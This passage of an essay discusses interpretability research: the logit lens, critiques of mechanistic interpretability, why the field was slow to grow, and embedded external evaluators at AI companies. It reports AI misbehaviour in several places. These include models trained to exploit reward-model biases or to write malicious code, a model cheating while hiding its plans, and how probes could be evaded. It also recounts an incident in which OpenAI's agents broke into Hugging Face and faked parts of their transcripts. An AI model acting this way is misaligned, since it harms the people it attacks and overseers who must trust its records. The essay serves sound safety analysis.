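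The lens is a fixed calculation from the model's own weights, so it can't produce a made-up explanation the way a describing model can. To check that its words relate to the computation, researchers can swap the strengths of two of them. If an activation has a strength of 5 along "France" and 1 along "China", they change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the answer then changed from "Paris" to "Beijing", that would be good evidence that the model uses that part of the activation.

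Researchers also tried the lens on models with known faults. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that, much like the one in the auditing game, had been trained to exploit biases in reward models. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These readings are impressive, but the researchers already knew which faults they were looking for.

People still have to interpret the words. One commenter on *A global workspace in language models*, a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, looked at the lens readings for a question from layer 18 onward. The list began with expressions of incredulity, followed by denial and then adverbs such as "honestly". "Yes" appeared around layers 45 to 52, then disappeared. This list could support almost any account of what the model was doing. A stricter test would give such lists to people who can't see the prompt or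 the reply, and count how often they identify a planted aim.

The lens also misses things. It has directions only for single tokens, although some extensions cover longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. So if "deceive" doesn't appear in a reading, the model may still be deceiving someone.

### The case against reverse-engineering

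In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued against relying on mechanistic interpretability. They were responding partly to Amodei's call for more interpretability research. They described language models as complex systems, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts, and compared studying them part by part to predicting the weather by following every molecule.

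Their second argument, about length, resembles Lillicrap and Kording's. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of that length would be over a billion times smaller than the weights. It might describe what the model usually does, but it would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

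Their third argument is the field's record. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts the team identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's results with autoencoders and conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

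The argument about length is again weaker against explaining a single case, such as a failure that has already happened. Rare failures that nobody has seen yet remain a problem for looking inside, but also for behavioural tests. The weather comparison can also support looking inside, because forecasters use mechanisms. They calculate how pressure, heat and moisture move the air, at a scale much larger than a molecule.

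Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, a white-box method that finds patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. So they disagree with mechanistic interpretability about the level at which to study the inside of a model, and they don't defend studying it only from outside.

Their judgment of the track record was reasonable in early 2025, though it gave little weight to the auditing game. Since then, companies have used internal evidence in safety tests and incident investigations. Much of that evidence comes from probes, steering and other methods that don't require circuits or a full list of features, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's position better than the hopes they criticised.

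### Defenders of complete understanding

Some researchers still want to reverse-engineer models completely. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse circuits, replied to DeepMind's pragmatic turn in December 2025 by pointing to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and explain a model's behaviour more faithfully. Cammarata's claim that nearly all neurons are readable, if it holds up, would also make complete reverse-engineering more realistic, although researchers would still have to explain the connections between neurons.

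A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected uses, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. This is true of some great discoveries, but the same argument could defend any research that has produced nothing useful. It is more persuasive alongside a separate sign of progress, such as the one Gao proposes.

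*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than black-box methods, and that if researchers keep only those that beat black-box methods on today's tasks, they will select for performance on those tasks and not for understanding. The post urges researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

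The goals do call for different tests. A company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a reading that is usually right, and should compare it with the cheapest monitor that does the same job. DeepMind's linear probe is excellent by this standard, even though the researchers couldn't say whether Gemma represents harmful intent as one idea or many. An explanation of how a model works should instead predict what the model will do when someone changes part of it or gives it an unfamiliar input, as the explanation of the modular-addition network did.

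A useful probe can also stop working without warning. Further training may change which direction carries the information. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe flagged something, the model might learn to represent the same thing in a way the probe can't detect, much as OpenAI's model learned to cheat without writing down its plans. Unless developers understand how the model uses the information and can look for such changes directly, they must retest the probe on every new version. That is easy for harmful requests but much harder for deception, because they have few confirmed examples of it.

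## What held the research back and what removed the obstacles

In the usual account, the black-box view itself held the research back. Researchers believed that nobody could read the inside of a neural network, so few tried, and the methods for reading it came late. In Amodei's version, it was "conventional wisdom for decades" that the task was impossible, and Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt it systematically.

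The black-box view held the research back only if the view was common, it kept people away, and more people looking would have been enough to produce the methods sooner. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people have tried to explain particular behaviours of neural networks for nearly as long as such networks have existed. He considers Olah unusual for wanting to understand everything inside them.

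### Why so few people looked

Few people looked inside the models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and found that papers on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only isolated papers up to 2022, and 23 in 2024. These last figures are too low, because much of the early work appeared on blogs and many people doing similar work used other names for it. Even so, the field was small. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers.

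The field's incentives seem to have held this research back more than any belief that it was hopeless. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many researchers who studied the inside of language models had struggled to find an audience. Machine learning at the time mostly meant classifying images. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any conference on computational linguistics. Beating the best score on a standard test was also an obvious success, while explaining last year's network was not. But benchmarks also helped, because once transformers rose to the top of the rankings on language tasks, many researchers wanted to know how they worked.

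Funding for research on explanations often went to explanations meant for users. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 to help people who work with AI systems understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them well. Its teams tested their explanations on users, which doesn't test whether an explanation matches what the system computed. The programme also helped pay for work on networks' internals at MIT, where David Bau and colleagues identified what individual units in image networks responded to, then switched units off to see what changed.

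Of the four premises behind the black-box view, the one that best fits this evidence is that studying behaviour from outside is enough.

### A workshop named after the black box

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing published studies of the linguistic structure inside neural networks as early as 2016. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, took place in 2018. Its organisers used "black box" to describe a problem to work on, and the workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave the subject its own track at its main conference. When Olah began to write about "mechanistic" interpretability that year, a community was already studying the inside of language models.

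Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that a second community, the mechanistic researchers, grew up alongside the older one in language processing. The mechanistic researchers started with image networks and moved to language models in 2021. Many came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought language models might endanger humanity and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems. As a result, many researchers in the older community did not know that the new one was growing.

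The older research community complains that newcomers rediscovered its methods. For example, Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' paper of that year on locating facts, but teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticized a paper on representation engineering in 2023 for failing to engage with about five years of work on the same topics. Popular tutorials made earlier work easier to overlook, because their reading lists on language models often began in 2021 or 2022.

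According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. The work on induction heads supports this claim, since it studied pairs of attention heads and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that it went beyond earlier studies of single heads. The newcomers also felt unwelcome. Amodei writes of "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He also mentions reports, which he qualifies with "if true", that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what looked like pretexts.

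Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, but anyone can check the dates of the precedents they list, so the charge that the newcomers repeated earlier work seems well founded. They also credit the newcomers with the field's popularity. Neither group held the black-box view, so that view doesn't explain any time they lost by ignoring each other.

### Weights that anyone could download

Closed weights may also have delayed the research. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, but from June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. Nobody could freely download a model of that size until July 2022, when an international group of researchers released BLOOM.

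The number of models available for study then grew quickly. Meta released Llama in February 2023, at first only to approved researchers. In April the research group EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of models each saved at 154 points during training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop. Alibaba's first Qwen models followed in August 2023 and Google's Gemma in February 2024.

If closed weights had been the main obstacle, results should have come soon after the weights did. These are the waits for five of the results described earlier:

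| Model | Weights released | Result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | November 2018 | Amnesic probing, June 2020 | 19 months |
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Name-completion circuit, November 2022 | 45 months |
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | Tracing and editing of facts, February 2022 | 27 months |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | Probes against autoencoders, March 2025 | 9 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Circuits made of neurons, November 2025 | 16 months |

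Five hand-picked cases can't establish a trend, but lack of access probably doesn't explain the wait for the name-completion circuit. GPT-2 small, where the circuit was found, runs on an ordinary laptop, and its weights had already been public for almost four years. For induction heads and modular addition, the researchers trained tiny networks themselves, which many university groups could have done.

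Access made more difference to which models people could study. Anthropic's employees produced both the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the Dallas attribution graph by working on the company's own closed models. Researchers also can't tell from weights alone where a behaviour came from. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes the data and code behind its models as well as the weights. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and then test targeted fixes.

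### Software, and someone to read the results

Researchers could always write their own code to save and replace activations, but they had to rewrite it for each kind of model. In 2022 Nanda released a library, now named TransformerLens, that does both with a few commands. Wang and colleagues built their analysis of GPT-2 small on an early version of it. A later library, nnsight, lets people run such experiments on large models hosted on someone else's computers. According to the Longterm Wiki, Goodfire's product Ember was the first commercial-style interface for examining and editing a hosted model's features.

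Other releases meant that people did not have to train their own sparse autoencoders. In July 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Anyone can look up the features such autoencoders find on Neuronpedia, a website that opened in 2023. About seven months after Gemma Scope appeared, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used its autoencoders in the study that found little practical benefit from them, a test that few people outside the large companies could have run without the release.

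Software improved partly because interest in the research grew, since people write tools for work they are already doing. The amount of labour required was an obstacle that depended less on interest. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, a person would have needed 25,600 hours, or nearly 13 working years. At the same speed, describing the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would have taken about 1,400 working years. AI models now write such descriptions, though not always well.

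This obstacle disappeared because language models such as GPT-4 became good enough to do the reading. Those models would not have arrived any sooner if researchers had abandoned the black-box view in 2010.

### Money and motive

Early funding for mechanistic interpretability came mostly from people worried about AI's dangers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, granted millions of dollars. A training programme called MATS, which began in 2021, became a main way into the field for people from other subjects. Anthropic, founded the same year, paid a team to work on interpretability full time. Its first papers on language models appeared that December.

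Charitable and laboratory money helped to produce the early results, and venture capital came later, largely in response to them. Templeton and colleagues published the features they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and Goodfire's founders started the company that June. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

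The price then rose sharply. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders reportedly spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

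### How long was the delay?

Some of the key ideas needed little equipment, which is the best evidence that the black-box view held research back. A computer from the 1990s could have trained the network that arranges five features in a pentagon. Amodei describes sparse autoencoders as an existing technique from signal processing, and says Arora and colleagues had described the basic idea of superposition in 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that language researchers had worked on sparse encodings since at least 2018. Yet the Anthropic team did not publish its results on a transformer until 2023. If ten times as many people had been looking, someone might well have combined these ideas earlier.

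But Anthropic's researchers are also the best evidence against the claim. They rejected the black-box view, had money and owned their models, yet they still got stuck. Amodei recalls that they soon found most neurons to be an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts, which blocked progress for a while. Nearly two years passed between their first paper on transformer circuits and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cammarata now disputes how tangled the neurons were. If he is right, a mistaken belief did delay the field, but researchers formed it by looking inside the models.

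The black-box view probably delayed the research by a few years, mainly by making the inside of a network seem not worth studying. The small number of researchers and the amount of reading required probably delayed it at least as much. The usual story implies a delay of decades, which is hard to defend. Nobody could have explained a transformer before the design appeared in 2017, and researchers explained induction heads only four and a half years later. Nobody could have labelled millions of features before AI could do the labelling.

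### Models that outsiders still cannot inspect

People outside the leading companies still can't inspect the strongest models, and even access to a company's offices may not help in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, spent six days on site. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR found that the agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

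Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He says the same of OpenAI's 51-page report, and concludes that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread". That is a fair reading of the reports, although it doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI tried to examine the model's internals. He accepts that current interpretability tools might not have handled such a long and complicated episode. OpenAI says that its monitor for written reasoning, a black-box method, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

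Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee.

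Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR would get employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their own terms.

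| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Access or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months, with selected models, training stages and data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Can sample the model's output at different stages and read its records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with full written reasoning, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
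| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Analyses model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Of the four arrangements, only Goodfire's has a task defined by looking inside the models. It is also the least independent, since Goodfire's findings go first to the company that tried to buy it. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

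Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

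By early December the arrangement with Apollo Research was in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).
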